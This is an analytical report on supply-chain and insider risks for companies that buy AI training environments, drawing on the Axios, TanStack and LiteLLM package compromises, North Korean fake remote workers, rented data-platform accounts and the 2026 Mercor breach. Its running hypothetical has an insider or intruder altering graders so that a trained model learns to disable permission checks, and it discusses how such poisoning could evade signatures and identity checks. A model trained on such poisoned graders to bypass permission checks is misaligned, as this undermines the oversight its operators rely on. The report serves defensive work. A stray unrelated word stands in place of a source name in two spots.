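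The attacker published version 1.14.1 directly from Saayman's account. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compared npm's public records for this version and the clean 1.14.0 before it. Only 1.14.0 has a record of trusted publishing. Saayman's email address had also changed to one the attacker controlled. Endor Labs adds that the Axios repository contains no matching change for 1.14.1, and calls the missing link to the release workflow a "critical forensic signal".

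The missing attestation was a good warning, but as VentureBeat points out, npm had no check to reject packages published without provenance by projects that normally include it. The malicious Axios versions stayed available for about three hours, partly because the attacker used Saayman's GitHub account to delete reports from people who had noticed. Outsiders first detected the attack about 40 minutes after it began, compared with roughly half an hour for TanStack. Two cases can't establish much, but the missing attestation doesn't seem to have sped up detection.

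The other malicious version, 0.30.4, belonged to an older line of Axios. Saayman said that this line still used a long-lived npm password, so its releases normally had no trusted-publishing record. Rejecting every release without that record would have blocked the malware, but also the line's legitimate releases. A vendor would create the same problem by signing only some of its deliveries. The buyer would get used to accepting unsigned files, so an attacker could send a malicious file without a signature.

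The Axios 1.x line used trusted publishing, and the malicious 1.14.1 release lacked a provenance record. The blog Adventures in Nodeland wrongly implies that Axios didn't use provenance, but it is probably right that provenance could have failed to stop the attacker. It argues that the attacker held the maintainer's real session, so the record would have "attested to exactly the right person." According to Datadog Security Labs, the attacker also controlled Saayman's GitHub account and might have been able to push a bad change through the release workflow and get a valid attestation. The record was missing because the attacker bypassed that workflow. If buyers started rejecting releases without attestations, competent attackers would presumably stop bypassing it.

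### Which attackers a signature check stops

The two attacks and the invented delivery make a fairly complete list. The second column assumes that the buyer checks every delivery against a rule about who may sign.

| Attacker | Does the check stop the delivery? | What the records show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who sends an impostor package or swaps files in storage | Yes | The files lack a valid signature from the vendor |
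| Thief with a stolen upload password, at a vendor that signs everything | Yes, if the buyer rejects unsigned files | The signature is missing, as with Axios 1.14.1 |
| Thief with a stolen upload password, at a vendor that signs only some deliveries | No | Nothing unusual, as with Axios 0.30.4 |
| Thief who signs with a contributor's stolen login | No | The victim's account, and a log entry the victim may not recognise |
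| Intruder inside the release process | No | Which run produced the files, as with TanStack |
| Contributor who writes the flaw | No | The contributor's account, if contributors sign personally |

The attestations on the TanStack packages helped investigators somewhat, because each one linked to the exact run that produced the package. Kurmi followed one link to a run whose tests had failed. But the links led to TanStack's own workflow, not to the attacker. The accounts behind the attack had no obvious owners, and TanStack was still asking whether one of them belonged to a real person. The attacker had labelled the malicious code with a made-up address imitating Anthropic's Claude. In the Axios case, npm's record named Saayman, who was the victim.

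### The same attack on an environment vendor

Suppose the vendor in the hypothetical delivery uses an automated workflow to collect its 400 tasks, build the container images, sign everything as release@vendor.example and upload it. An intruder breaks into that workflow and alters 8 graders after the reviewers have approved them.

The delivery would pass every check in the buyer's rule because the workflow computed the hashes after the intruder altered the graders. As with a dishonest vendor engineer, only personal signatures from the contractors and reviewers would expose the changes.

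The container images are harder to protect. A contractor can sign a prompt or grader he wrote, but the workflow builds the image after he has finished, and nobody has an earlier version to compare it with. An intruder who knew about the personal signatures would leave the graders alone and change something they depend on in the image, such as a test file. To catch that, the vendor or buyer could build each image again on an unconnected system and compare the two. Build tools often write the current time into the files they produce, so the hashes may differ even if nobody tampered with either build. Whoever compares the images would have to remove such differences first or compare them file by file.

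A person could also approve each delivery before it goes out. In May 2026 npm introduced staged publishing, an optional setting that holds a new release until somebody approves it with a second login factor. GitHub describes this as cutting the link between a compromised workflow and the distribution of malware. Approving releases may be tedious for an open-source project that publishes dozens of packages at a time, but it would take little effort for a vendor that sends one $400,000 delivery. The approver would need something to check, such as the contractors' hashes, the second build and the outcome of the run, because he couldn't spot a bad hash just by reading a list of 1,200.

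A similar attack on the vendor would be much harder for its customers to detect. Security companies scan npm constantly, and the TanStack malware contained plenty of signs they could find, including a huge scrambled file and code that stole passwords. GitHub's Dependabot tool now waits three days before proposing a newly released version, so that somebody has time to notice a bad one. Hardly anyone outside the vendor and its customers sees an environment delivery, so waiting would help only if someone inspected the delivery in that time. An altered grader might differ from an honest one by a single line. It would steal nothing, contact no strange server and quite possibly break no tests. The flaw might go unnoticed until the vendor discovered the intrusion for some other reason, or until somebody wondered why the trained model kept disabling permission checks.

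An environment can also pick up malware without anyone attacking the vendor. Many coding tasks contain a copy of a real software project and the packages it needs. If a vendor built the image for such a task on the evening of 11 May, and the project was set to install the newest version of a TanStack package, the malware could have ended up in the image. npm removed the malicious versions from its registry, but it can't remove them from an image that a vendor has already signed and sold.

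## Remote workers hired under false identities

A signature ties a grader to an account, but the vendor still has to find out who is using that account. The best-documented test of how well companies do this comes from North Korea, whose government has skilled programmers take remote jobs abroad under false names and send their pay home. *North Koreans infiltrated Canadian workforce in weapons financing scheme, CBC documentary finds* (Sadek, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate that they bring in $250 million to $600 million a year. *How North Korean agents infiltrated the Canadian government as its workers* (The World, 2026) gives a higher US Treasury estimate of about $800 million in 2024 from the United States alone.

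These workers mostly want a salary, and many do the job for as long as they can keep it. Nobody has publicly reported one of them altering training material, so the cases are poor evidence of how often someone would try to poison an environment. They do show how far a false identity can get against ordinary hiring checks.

### The engineer KnowBe4 hired

In 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, needed a software engineer for its internal AI team. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) describes how the successful applicant got through each stage of hiring. He sent a résumé and a stock photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4 interviewed him on video four times and confirmed that he looked like the photograph. Its background check came back clear because he was using a real American's stolen identity. The company also checked his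 references, then sent him a laptop.

The applicant passed all of these checks. The interviewers compared his face with a photograph he had supplied himself, and the background check compared the name he gave with the records of the real person who has that name. Sjouwerman describes no step in which anyone compared the applicant's face with an official photograph of the real American, as a document check with a face match is supposed to do.

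The laptop started loading malware as soon as it arrived. At 9:55 pm on 15 July its security software raised alerts, and KnowBe4's security team asked the new engineer what was going on. He said he was following a guide to fix a slow router. He claimed to be unavailable for a call, then stopped answering, and the team isolated the laptop at about 10:20. KnowBe4 says it lost no data because it keeps new employees in a highly restricted part of its network.

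Looking back, KnowBe4 found that the engineer had used inconsistent names and that it might not have vetted his references properly. It admits in a later paper, *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere*, that it was partly lucky. Malware exposed the engineer, who might have lasted for months if he had quietly done his job. This matters to environment buyers because a contributor who alters a grader only edits a file that he is supposed to edit.

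### Laptops and identity cards

Sending equipment to a home address seems a good test of where somebody lives. CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, tried this with a suspected North Korean who said he was in Toronto. According to The World, CBC reporters invented a cryptocurrency company, offered him a job and insisted that he accept delivery of a laptop. The day after the interview, he wrote that he had to leave Canada immediately and asked them to send the laptop to Indonesia.

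The test fails when the worker has a local accomplice. In a "laptop farm", someone in the right country receives the laptops and keeps them running while the workers control them from abroad. Fortune (2025) reports that one American host, Christina Chapman, also installed the remote-access software and filled in identity forms. Hosts are not hard to find. Tom's Hardware's *Canadian Mounties raid home of unwitting occupant hosting North Korean laptop farm* reports that a homeowner in British Columbia hosted several laptops in return for 20% of the workers' income after meeting someone on the freelance site Fiverr. One was for a job at Telus, a large telecoms company.

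Document checks have failed too. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) describes five cases from the security company Huntress. At one employer, two workers submitted Chinese identity cards during onboarding. The cards had the same validity dates and street, and the photographs of their backs showed the same physical damage because they were of the same card. Each card might have passed on its own, but comparing them exposed the forgery. In another part of the investigation, three employees' login activity peaked at 9 a.m. Pyongyang time.

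Video interviews are also becoming weaker evidence of identity. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated a cell that used AI in its interviews. *North Korea's best exploit is your org chart* (Kim, 2026) describes workers feeding synthetic faces and voices into live calls.

### How many get through

American prosecutors have mostly caught the people who supply identities and addresses. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to help workers get jobs at more than 100 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. In April 2026 they were sentenced to 108 and 92 months, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ’s Big Win in North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme*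 (2026). The scheme brought in more than $5 million, or roughly $50,000 per company, which looks more like several months' pay than stolen money.

Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, was sentenced to 60 months for selling stolen American identities that workers used to get jobs at 40 companies (Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*). Two other laptop farm hosts, Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, got 18 months each. Their separate schemes reached almost 70 companies, according to CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*, and the Justice Department counted them as the seventh and eighth laptop farmers sentenced in five months. In October 2026, American authorities announced that they had searched more than 40 sites in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices, in a scheme involving over 70 companies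 (The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*, 2026). Some employers may appear in more than one of these cases, so adding the totals could count them twice.

Prosecutors count only the schemes they find. The security company Material Security has tried to count attempts as well, by following suspected North Korean personas through its customers' hiring. Help Net Security's *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (2026) gives the results for one year:

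- 2,429 personas made contact with an employer.
- 1,100 of them reached an interview or a later stage.
- 27 reached onboarding, which covers offer letters, background checks, equipment requests and first-day setup.

About one in 90 reached onboarding, but that count leaves out any persona that Material failed to recognise, and those are presumably the best ones. Of the 27 applicants, 18 were in another employer's hiring process at the same time. ITPro's *Fake IT worker schemes are ramping up* cites research by Recorded Future on a group that had created at least 22 personas and whose workers sent up to 60 applications a day.

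### Renting an account on a data platform

A person who wants to write training tasks may borrow someone else's real identity instead of inventing one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes the trade in accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI that pays contractors to produce training data. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Canada or Spain earns much more than one registered in Kenya. Workers in poorer countries therefore buy or rent accounts from people in richer ones.

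AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a Spanish resident and let a man with a Kenyan phone number begin opening an Outlier account for them. Because Outlier checks for VPNs, he connected through a residential proxy, which made his traffic appear to come from an ordinary Spanish home. He then entered the reporters' Spanish phone number, and Outlier texted a verification request and asked for photo ID. The reporters stopped there. If they had continued, they would have uploaded a willing person's genuine ID, and someone else would have done the work.

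In a second test, the reporters advertised for people to work on the reporters' accounts for 40% of the earnings. Several Kenyans replied. One said that a Canadian account owner already gave him 50%, and he sent a picture of the account.

Much of this evidence may be unreliable because it comes from people who make a living by breaking rules. One seller took $100 from the reporters for an account and never delivered it. But Business Insider's *AI training is booming* supports the general picture. It found at least 100 Facebook groups selling real and fake accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. It also obtained internal documents showing that Scale AI had fought duplicate accounts and VPN misuse for years.

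The platforms do run checks. Contributors to Outlier supply their ID and tax details, and according to the privacy company DeleteMe, Outlier also collects device data, IP addresses and information from screening vendors. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it also uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect fraud. These checks seem to catch some people, since a man who managed a team of Kenyan workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for reasons he couldn't work out. Mercor appears to collect even more. Bindley (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal that lawsuits allege a breach there exposed recorded interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers.

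AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier didn't answer directly.

None of these reports describes a renter planting a flaw, and most of Outlier's work is not building environments. But in the invented delivery, an attacker who rented the culprit's account would make a profit while planting the flaws. The culprit's 16 tasks sell for $16,000. If the vendor passes on two thirds of its income, as Mercor does, the account earns about $10,700. At a 60/40 split, the owner keeps $6,400 and the attacker gets $4,300.

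### Four levels of assurance

A vendor can choose how much to find out about its contributors. The costs below are rough estimates for the 25 contractors in the invented delivery, based on ordinary commercial prices. The workplace estimate assumes that each task takes one day and that a desk and a share of a supervisor's time cost $100 a day.

| Level | Cost for 25 contractors | What it stops | What it leaves open |
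|---|---|---|---|
| Email account | Almost nothing | Very little | Anyone who opens, buys or borrows an account |
| Document with face match | Under $100 | A stolen name with the wrong face | Good forgeries, synthetic video, accounts lent after the check |
| Background check | $1,000 to $2,500 | Invented people with no history, and people with a known record | Stolen identities, lent accounts, anyone with a clean past |
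| Supervised workplace | About $40,000 | Lent accounts and remote control from abroad | An impostor who turns up in person, if nobody checks documents at the door |

An email account is weak evidence of identity because it is so cheap to buy. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a site advertising "verified" social media and email accounts for $2.10 to $40. An impostor can also earn trust over time. The person behind the backdoor in the xz compression tool spent about two years doing so under a name that nobody has publicly linked to a real person.

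Document checks and background checks are much more effective together than apart. KnowBe4's background check was accurate, but it described someone other than the man the company hired. A good face match against a genuine document would probably have exposed him. A vendor could do both checks for every contractor for less than 1% of the price of the delivery, so there seems to be little reason not to.

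Neither check helps once the right person has passed it and handed over the login. This happens in ride-hailing. Fortune (2025) says that drivers for most services need a valid ID and must pass a background check, yet the Tech Transparency Project's *For Sale on Facebook* found 80 Facebook groups, with more than 800,000 members combined, trading in driver accounts. An environment vendor could ask for a new face match each time a contributor submits a task. For 16 tasks, the account's owner would then have to be available 16 times instead of once, which would put off some owners and make the others ask for more money.

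A supervised workplace is a proper solution to lent accounts, but it costs about a tenth of the contract price. The bigger drawback is probably that a vendor relying on doctors and lawyers who work in the evenings would lose most of them if they had to come to an office. Meeting each contractor once in person to check their documents is a reasonable compromise. The security consultant Tracey Hannan-Jones told ITPro that any organisation hiring IT contractors without doing so is "potentially exposed". The meeting would stop an applicant who is in Pyongyang, unless he can send somebody else. *How One Company Finally Exposed North Korea's Massive Remote Workers Scam*, a summary of NBC News reporting, mentions an American accomplice who obtained an ID that gave access to government facilities.

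A real person who takes a bribe, or whose family has been threatened, passes all four levels. The documents are genuine, the face matches, the record is clean, and the supervisor sees the right person typing. A real person who has been deceived can pass too. In October 2026 thieves took roughly $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and Binance says the operation included a fake job interview. Kim describes the target as a real employee whom a fake employer had recruited. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

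Identity checks still affect what happens after someone finds the flaw. If the bribed contributor worked under his own name, investigators can question him, and he may tell them who paid him. If he worked through a rented account, its owner can truthfully deny writing the graders but should know something about who did. If he used a stolen identity, as at KnowBe4, the name on the record belongs to a victim.

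### When only the vendor knows the names

British Columbia's government has been in roughly the position of an environment buyer. Canadian HR Reporter's *Suspected North Korean operatives worked for B.C. government* (2026) describes four programmers who worked on the province's business registry and whom CBC believes to be North Korean. A staffing firm supplied them under a contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, about the size of a typical environment deal. The first, who called himself Kevin Zhang, recommended the other three as former colleagues.

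When CBC asked for records, the ministry where Zhang had worked said it could find no employee by that name. The staffing firm had the names and the emails in which the four kept changing their bank details. The firm's owner said he had no idea whom he was placing because he had hired them remotely. He said the province made the final hiring decisions after what would have been a 30-minute interview about technical skills. A buyer of environments typically doesn't meet contributors, so it would probably know even less.

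The contract could require the vendor to report on its contributors without naming them. For each numbered contributor, the vendor would state which checks it ran, when, and through which company. It would also disclose which contributors share a bank account or a device, and who recommended whom. In the British Columbia case, knowing who recommended whom would have led directly from one suspicious worker to the other three.

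If contributors sign their work, the buyer has the time of every signature. It can compare these times with normal working hours in the country where the vendor says the contributor lives, much as Huntress did with its login records. Many honest people work at night, so odd hours would only be a reason to ask about them.

Someone should also check that the vendor did what it claims. Canada's auditor general examined 106 federal contracts with another staffing firm, GC Strategies, and The Hill Times reports that in 21% of them the government had no documents showing that it had confirmed security clearances. The affair involved allegations of procurement fraud but no agents of foreign states. If 5 of the 25 contractors in the invented delivery had missing records, an auditor who inspected 10 files at random would have a 94% chance of finding at least one. The auditor could be an outside firm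 that tells the buyer the result but not the contractors' names.

A buyer that checks one vendor at a time still misses people who appear at several. Material saw 41% of its personas at more than one organisation, and a private investigator told CBC that several companies had each been tracking Zhang and had different information. Large technology companies use many suppliers. SOMO, a research organisation, linked Amazon to 18 data firms, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. If one vendor removes a contributor, that person can apply to another, and the buyer would see only a new contributor number.

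Vendors could send contributors' scrambled document numbers to an outside service that reports only whether another vendor has banned the same person. This would catch people who reuse an identity, but not people who buy a new one. Comparing faces would catch more, because a name is easier to change than a face, but it would require pooling the biometric data of tens or hundreds of thousands of people. beSpacific quotes figures of around 30,000 professionals a week at Mercor and more than 700,000 at Scale AI. Anyone who stole that data could use it to impersonate the contributors.

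## The 2026 Mercor breach: a vendor compromised through its own supplier

On 31 March 2026 Mercor confirmed that an attack on a piece of open-source software had affected it. An extortion group claims to have taken about four terabytes of data from the company, including passport scans and recorded interviews. This is probably the closest public case to an attack on bought environments, because intruders apparently got inside a company that sells them. But nobody has reported that the intruders altered anything Mercor delivered.

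### From a security scanner to Mercor

The software was LiteLLM, a Python library for connecting applications to AI services. Its makers ran Trivy, a free security scanner, in the automated process that built and published each release. TeamPCP, the group later linked to the TanStack attack, had already tampered with Trivy.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how this gave the attackers control of the library's releases. The release process didn't require a fixed version of Trivy, and it picked up a compromised one. All the steps of the process shared one environment, which held the passwords for publishing releases, so the scanner could read the password for PyPI, the main registry of Python packages.

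The attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 soon after, without changing the source code on GitHub. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It ran in 1.82.7 when a program loaded the library, and in 1.82.8 whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program loaded LiteLLM.

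Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* describes how the second version kept launching copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose researchers then found it at 11:48. The attackers flooded the public warning with spam and used a maintainer's account to close it as "not planned". As with TanStack, the attack might have lasted much longer if the malware had been better written.

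LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but Integrity360 says PyPI blocked them at 13:38, three hours after the first upload. Integrity360 also says they were discovered more than an hour after that upload, which conflicts with LiteLLM's figure. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems.

The attack did not affect people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, because its makers had fixed the exact version of every component. Since the attack, LiteLLM has also signed its Docker images with Sigstore's cosign tool, using the same key for every release. The signatures help only if that key is kept well away from the release process, because the attackers would also have taken a signing key stored beside the PyPI password in March.

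The last step, from LiteLLM to Mercor, is the least certain. Mercor says only that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Hartman (2026) writes in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that the intruders reportedly got in with a stolen login for Tailscale, a service that gives staff remote access to a company's private network. A stolen login would fit malware built to collect secrets. But Nolan (2026) wrote in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that it wasn't clear how the extortion group Lapsus$ had obtained the data.

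The public knows which vendor the intruders entered and which software they probably used to do it, but it isn't clear which group they belonged to. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points to TeamPCP, although the claims came under the Lapsus$ name. Researchers at the security company Wiz think the two groups have been working together.

### What Mercor confirmed and what others claim

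Mercor made its announcement after Lapsus$ claimed the theft, according to SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. Most of the details newspapers have repeated since come from the extortionists or people suing Mercor.

| Claim | Who makes it | Has Mercor confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor | Yes |
| Mercor contained the incident and hired outside investigators | Mercor | Yes |
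| Intruders took about 4 terabytes | Lapsus$ | No |
| This included 939 GB of source code and a 211 GB user database | Lapsus$ | No |
| It also included about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, among them passports | Lapsus$ | No |
| The breach exposed more than 40,000 people | A contractor's lawsuit | No |
| The breach exposed customers' training methods | Unconfirmed press reports | No |
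| Somebody altered an environment or a grader | Nobody | |

TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) said that Mercor had not validated the claim that four terabytes of data were exposed. Two days earlier, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) had said that Mercor "found" this, but that seems to be loose wording rather than a confirmation.

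There is some evidence that the theft was real. Lapsus$ published samples, which according to Nolan appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The claimed sizes are also plausible, since three terabytes spread over 40,000 people is 75 megabytes each, roughly a 20-minute video at low quality. But this calculation only shows that the claims are consistent with each other, which could also be true of invented claims.

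The 939 GB of source code probably includes change histories, container images or data, because text written by programmers takes up very little space. Coding environments are made of these things, so the thieves may have copied some of Mercor's environments, though nobody has said so publicly.

The lawsuits add little independent evidence. The first plaintiff, Lisa Gill, filed on 1 April, the day after Mercor's announcement. She dated the LiteLLM attack to 27 March, three days later than LiteLLM does. Several news outlets made the same mistake, so she had probably seen the same early reports.

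### Identity records as a target

A vendor that checks the identities of tens of thousands of contributors ends up with a large store of their documents. If Lapsus$ is telling the truth, the thieves have both passports and interview videos from Mercor, and could presumably match many of the passports to videos of the same people.

Mercor's files would be very useful to an impostor. The man KnowBe4 hired had only a stolen name and a doctored stock photograph. A thief with Mercor's files might have a real expert's name, passport and several minutes of footage of the person's face and voice. He could use the footage to make a synthetic face for a video check, and answer the interview questions much as the real person did. Many of Mercor's contractors are doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose qualifications other vendors would want. Nobody has yet reported the Mercor data being used this way.

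LiteLLM told its users to replace every password and key on an affected machine, which is tedious but works. Contractors can also replace their passports, but they have no similar remedy if images of their faces are stolen.

A theft like this also weakens the records of vendors that the thieves never touched. Suppose the culprit in the invented delivery had once worked for Mercor. When the buyer finds the 8 altered graders, the culprit can say that an impostor signed up with his stolen passport, which is also what an innocent contractor would say. Investigators would need other evidence to tell whether he was lying, such as the bank account that received the money or the device that submitted the graders.

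Vendors could hand identity checks to a specialist and keep only the result. The specialist would then hold the identity data, perhaps with better security, but specialists are attractive targets too. Muncaster (2026), in *Multiple Class Action Lawsuits Filed Against IDScan*, reports that several victims of a breach of driver's licence data sued IDScan, the company they believe responsible.

Deleting the scans after each check would be safer, but it would destroy evidence. Huntress exposed two forged Chinese identity cards by comparing them, which it couldn't have done if the employer had kept only a note that both had passed. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the scans and give the key to an outside party, such as a law firm, that releases it only in a dispute. An intruder who copied the vendor's whole database would then be unable to read the scans.

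Vendors could share scrambled document numbers to catch banned contributors, but simply hashing a nine-digit passport number doesn't protect it. A thief can hash all one billion possibilities on a laptop in minutes and find the match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, as long as the thief doesn't get the key too.

### What an intruder could have altered

Copying a file and changing it usually require different permissions, and nobody outside the investigation knows which ones the intruders had. According to Hartman's summary of Wiz's research on other TeamPCP break-ins, the group tests stolen cloud keys with an automated tool and within 24 hours starts listing the victim's storage and container systems, where a vendor would typically keep its finished environments.

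An intruder with permission to change files could have altered graders after review, like the intruder in the invented vendor's release workflow. The buyer would see the vendor's name on the delivery and a contractor's name on each altered grader, and would suspect the contractor. An innocent person could then lose her job because of the attribution, while the intruder went on working.

No alteration has been reported, but that is only weak evidence that none happened. Someone who wanted to poison a model would keep quiet about it, unlike extortionists, who make money by announcing what they have done. Mercor's investigators may have looked for changed files, but Mercor doesn't appear to have published their findings. Still, both groups seem to be after money, and there are easier ways to make it from a break-in than teaching somebody's model to disable permission checks.

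LiteLLM's own audit is a good model for how a vendor could check. For each earlier release that it vouches for, LiteLLM downloaded the published file, computed its hash, searched it for signs of the malware and compared its contents with the source code on GitHub. This worked because the attackers hadn't changed the source code.

An environment vendor could likewise compare each delivered grader with the version the contractor submitted. But if both versions are stored on the network the intruder entered, he may have changed both. The vendor needs to compare against a record the intruder couldn't reach, such as contractors' signatures in a log whose root hash the buyer saved earlier.

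The buyer can narrow the search by date. If the intruder got in through LiteLLM, he had no access before 24 March and couldn't have changed copies the buyer downloaded before then. But some buyers may fetch container images from the vendor's storage each time a training run starts, which would expose their older tasks too.

### Who imposed a penalty

Mercor's most serious commercial setback came in early April, when Meta paused their work together indefinitely. Meta made no public comment at first, but by 23 April a spokesperson had confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal and said that Meta was investigating, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

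OpenAI continued its current projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. Anthropic made no public comment at the time, according to The Next Web, though GRC Report says the company was reviewing its possible exposure. Google was reportedly conducting a similar review.

These customers all seem to have worried about their secrets leaking. A vendor that works for several developers knows how each one selects and labels its data, and Futurism argues that the companies mostly feared losing their lead to competitors. None is reported to have rechecked its environments for tampering. Stopping new projects would not address tampering in tasks a customer was already training on. A customer that feared tampering would set aside recent deliveries until someone had compared them with a clean copy.

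Meta may also have found it easier than the others to stop working with Mercor, because it had bought 49% of Scale AI, a Mercor competitor, in June 2025. Whether this influenced the decision isn't known.

Contractors sued over the breach, and Gill's case was the first. Futurism counted five lawsuits in mid-April, and PYMNTS cited a count of at least seven on 23 April. These are separate from three earlier class actions about whether Mercor wrongly treats its workers as independent contractors. Mercor said it would "strongly dispute the speculative claims", and no outcome appears to be public as of November 2026.

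Some of the complaints are about how Mercor vetted and monitored its contractors. One plaintiff alleges that Mercor collected background checks and shared them with partners in violation of federal regulations. Others object that it monitored contractors' computers and passed the data to clients. A buyer trying to detect rented accounts would ask a vendor for much the same information, and the vendor could face similar lawsuits for collecting or sharing it.

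Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026) claims that by 9 April Mercor had not reported the attack to state attorneys general, which may have broken the law. The firm was looking for clients to sue Mercor, so its view of the law is not neutral.

### Mercor by late 2026

The breach doesn't seem to have slowed Mercor's growth. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier and exceeded its total for 2025. By June its annualized monthly revenue was $2 billion, 茄子 reports, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still among its main customers.

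On 10 November Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation of October 2025, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Nvidia was among the investors. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reports that, according to chief executive Brendan Foody, Mercor had $250 million in gross sales in the latest month and more than 100 customers, over twice as many as a year before. Foody has an incentive to present the company well, but the investors presumably saw its accounts.

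The lawsuits could still cost Mercor money. If it eventually paid $1,000 to each of 40,000 people, the total would be $40 million, or about half of what it keeps from one month's sales after paying its contractors. That would be a substantial loss, but small next to the $750 million it has just raised.

Mercor's growth can't show what the breach cost, because the company might have grown even faster without it. Meta's share of its earlier revenue isn't public. Other customers may have stayed because thousands of companies were exposed to the same attack, which gave them little reason to think another vendor was safer. Leaving would also have cut them off from Mercor's experts, who are hard to replace quickly. Hornstein, in *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, points out that Mercor depends so heavily on a few AI companies that losing one to a rival is a serious risk. Those customers could therefore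 have done Mercor serious harm by leaving.

On 9 July Mercor moved further into environments by announcing the purchase of Deeptune, a startup that specialises in designing them. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) notes that Foody had personally invested in Deeptune earlier, which raises a question about conflicts of interest. The purchase also matters to buyers, because Deeptune's environments now belong to the company that intruders reportedly entered in the spring, and a future break-in at Mercor might reach them too.

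The penalty Meta imposed lasted longer than the others. 茄子 reported in late July that Meta had not resumed work with Mercor, and no later report of its return has appeared. In November Foody wrote that over two years Mercor had built training data "for every frontier lab", but that could include work done before the breach, so it doesn't show whether Meta came back.

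## Warranties in vendor contracts and signed statements to the US government

Meta could pause its work with Mercor without proving that anything was wrong with the data it had bought. But a customer that wants its money back has to show that the vendor broke a promise in the contract.

No contract for RL environments appears to be public, probably in part because both sides agree to keep such deals secret. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), the company's standard terms for buying services, bars either party from making a public statement about the agreement without the other's written approval. Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024) makes the agreement confidential. A buyer that traced a poisoned grader to its vendor might therefore need the vendor's permission before telling the rest of the industry.

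These two documents are still a useful guide to what a large buyer asks for and what a large seller offers when nobody negotiates.

### Which promise the altered graders would break

In the invented delivery, one contractor altered 8 of 400 graders so that they reward disabling a permission check. Whether the vendor has broken its contract depends on the wording:

| The vendor's promise | Do the 8 altered graders break it? |
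|---|---|
| The contributors named in our records wrote the tasks | No, the contractor on record wrote them |
| The files contain no malicious code | Arguable |
| The tasks meet the agreed specification | Yes, if the specification describes what a grader should reward |
| To our knowledge, the tasks contain no planted flaw | No, the vendor didn't know |
| A second person solved every task without seeing the answer | Only if nobody did |

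Lawyers wrote the usual warranty against malicious code with viruses in mind. It clearly covers malware, such as the code that attackers put into LiteLLM. But an altered grader doesn't steal anything or damage a computer, so the vendor could argue that it is just a bad test. If the contractor had instead changed a sentence in a rubric, the change would not involve any code.

A promise about the specification avoids this problem, because the buyer only has to show that a grader passes wrong answers or fails right ones, not that anybody meant harm. But vendors make plenty of honest mistakes, so one that promised perfect graders would almost always be in breach. It would probably insist on an allowance for errors, say 2% of the tasks, which would cover 8 flawed tasks out of 400. The contract would then have to exclude deliberate flaws from the allowance, and the buyer would again have to prove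 intent.

The words "to our knowledge" limit a promise to what the vendor knew. If only its executives' knowledge counts, the vendor hasn't broken the promise even when one of its contractors knew it was false. The wording also gives the vendor a reason not to investigate. Buyers often ask to add "after reasonable inquiry", which requires the vendor to do at least some checking.

Most published AI clauses protect buyers against copyright and privacy claims. In the customer's version of SCL's *AI Clauses Project* (2023), a set of model terms from the Society for Computers and Law, the supplier promises that it has the permissions and licences to use its training data. In a contract excerpt in Law Insider's *Data Usage for AI Sample Clauses*, the seller promises that it obtained its data lawfully and will show the buyer its records of where the data came from. *Contractual considerations*,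 from the law firm Reed Smith, mentions data poisoning as a risk that customers may consider, but a clause written for lawful data doesn't cover a grader that is lawful but contains a harmful line. The source records could still help the buyer find out who wrote that line.

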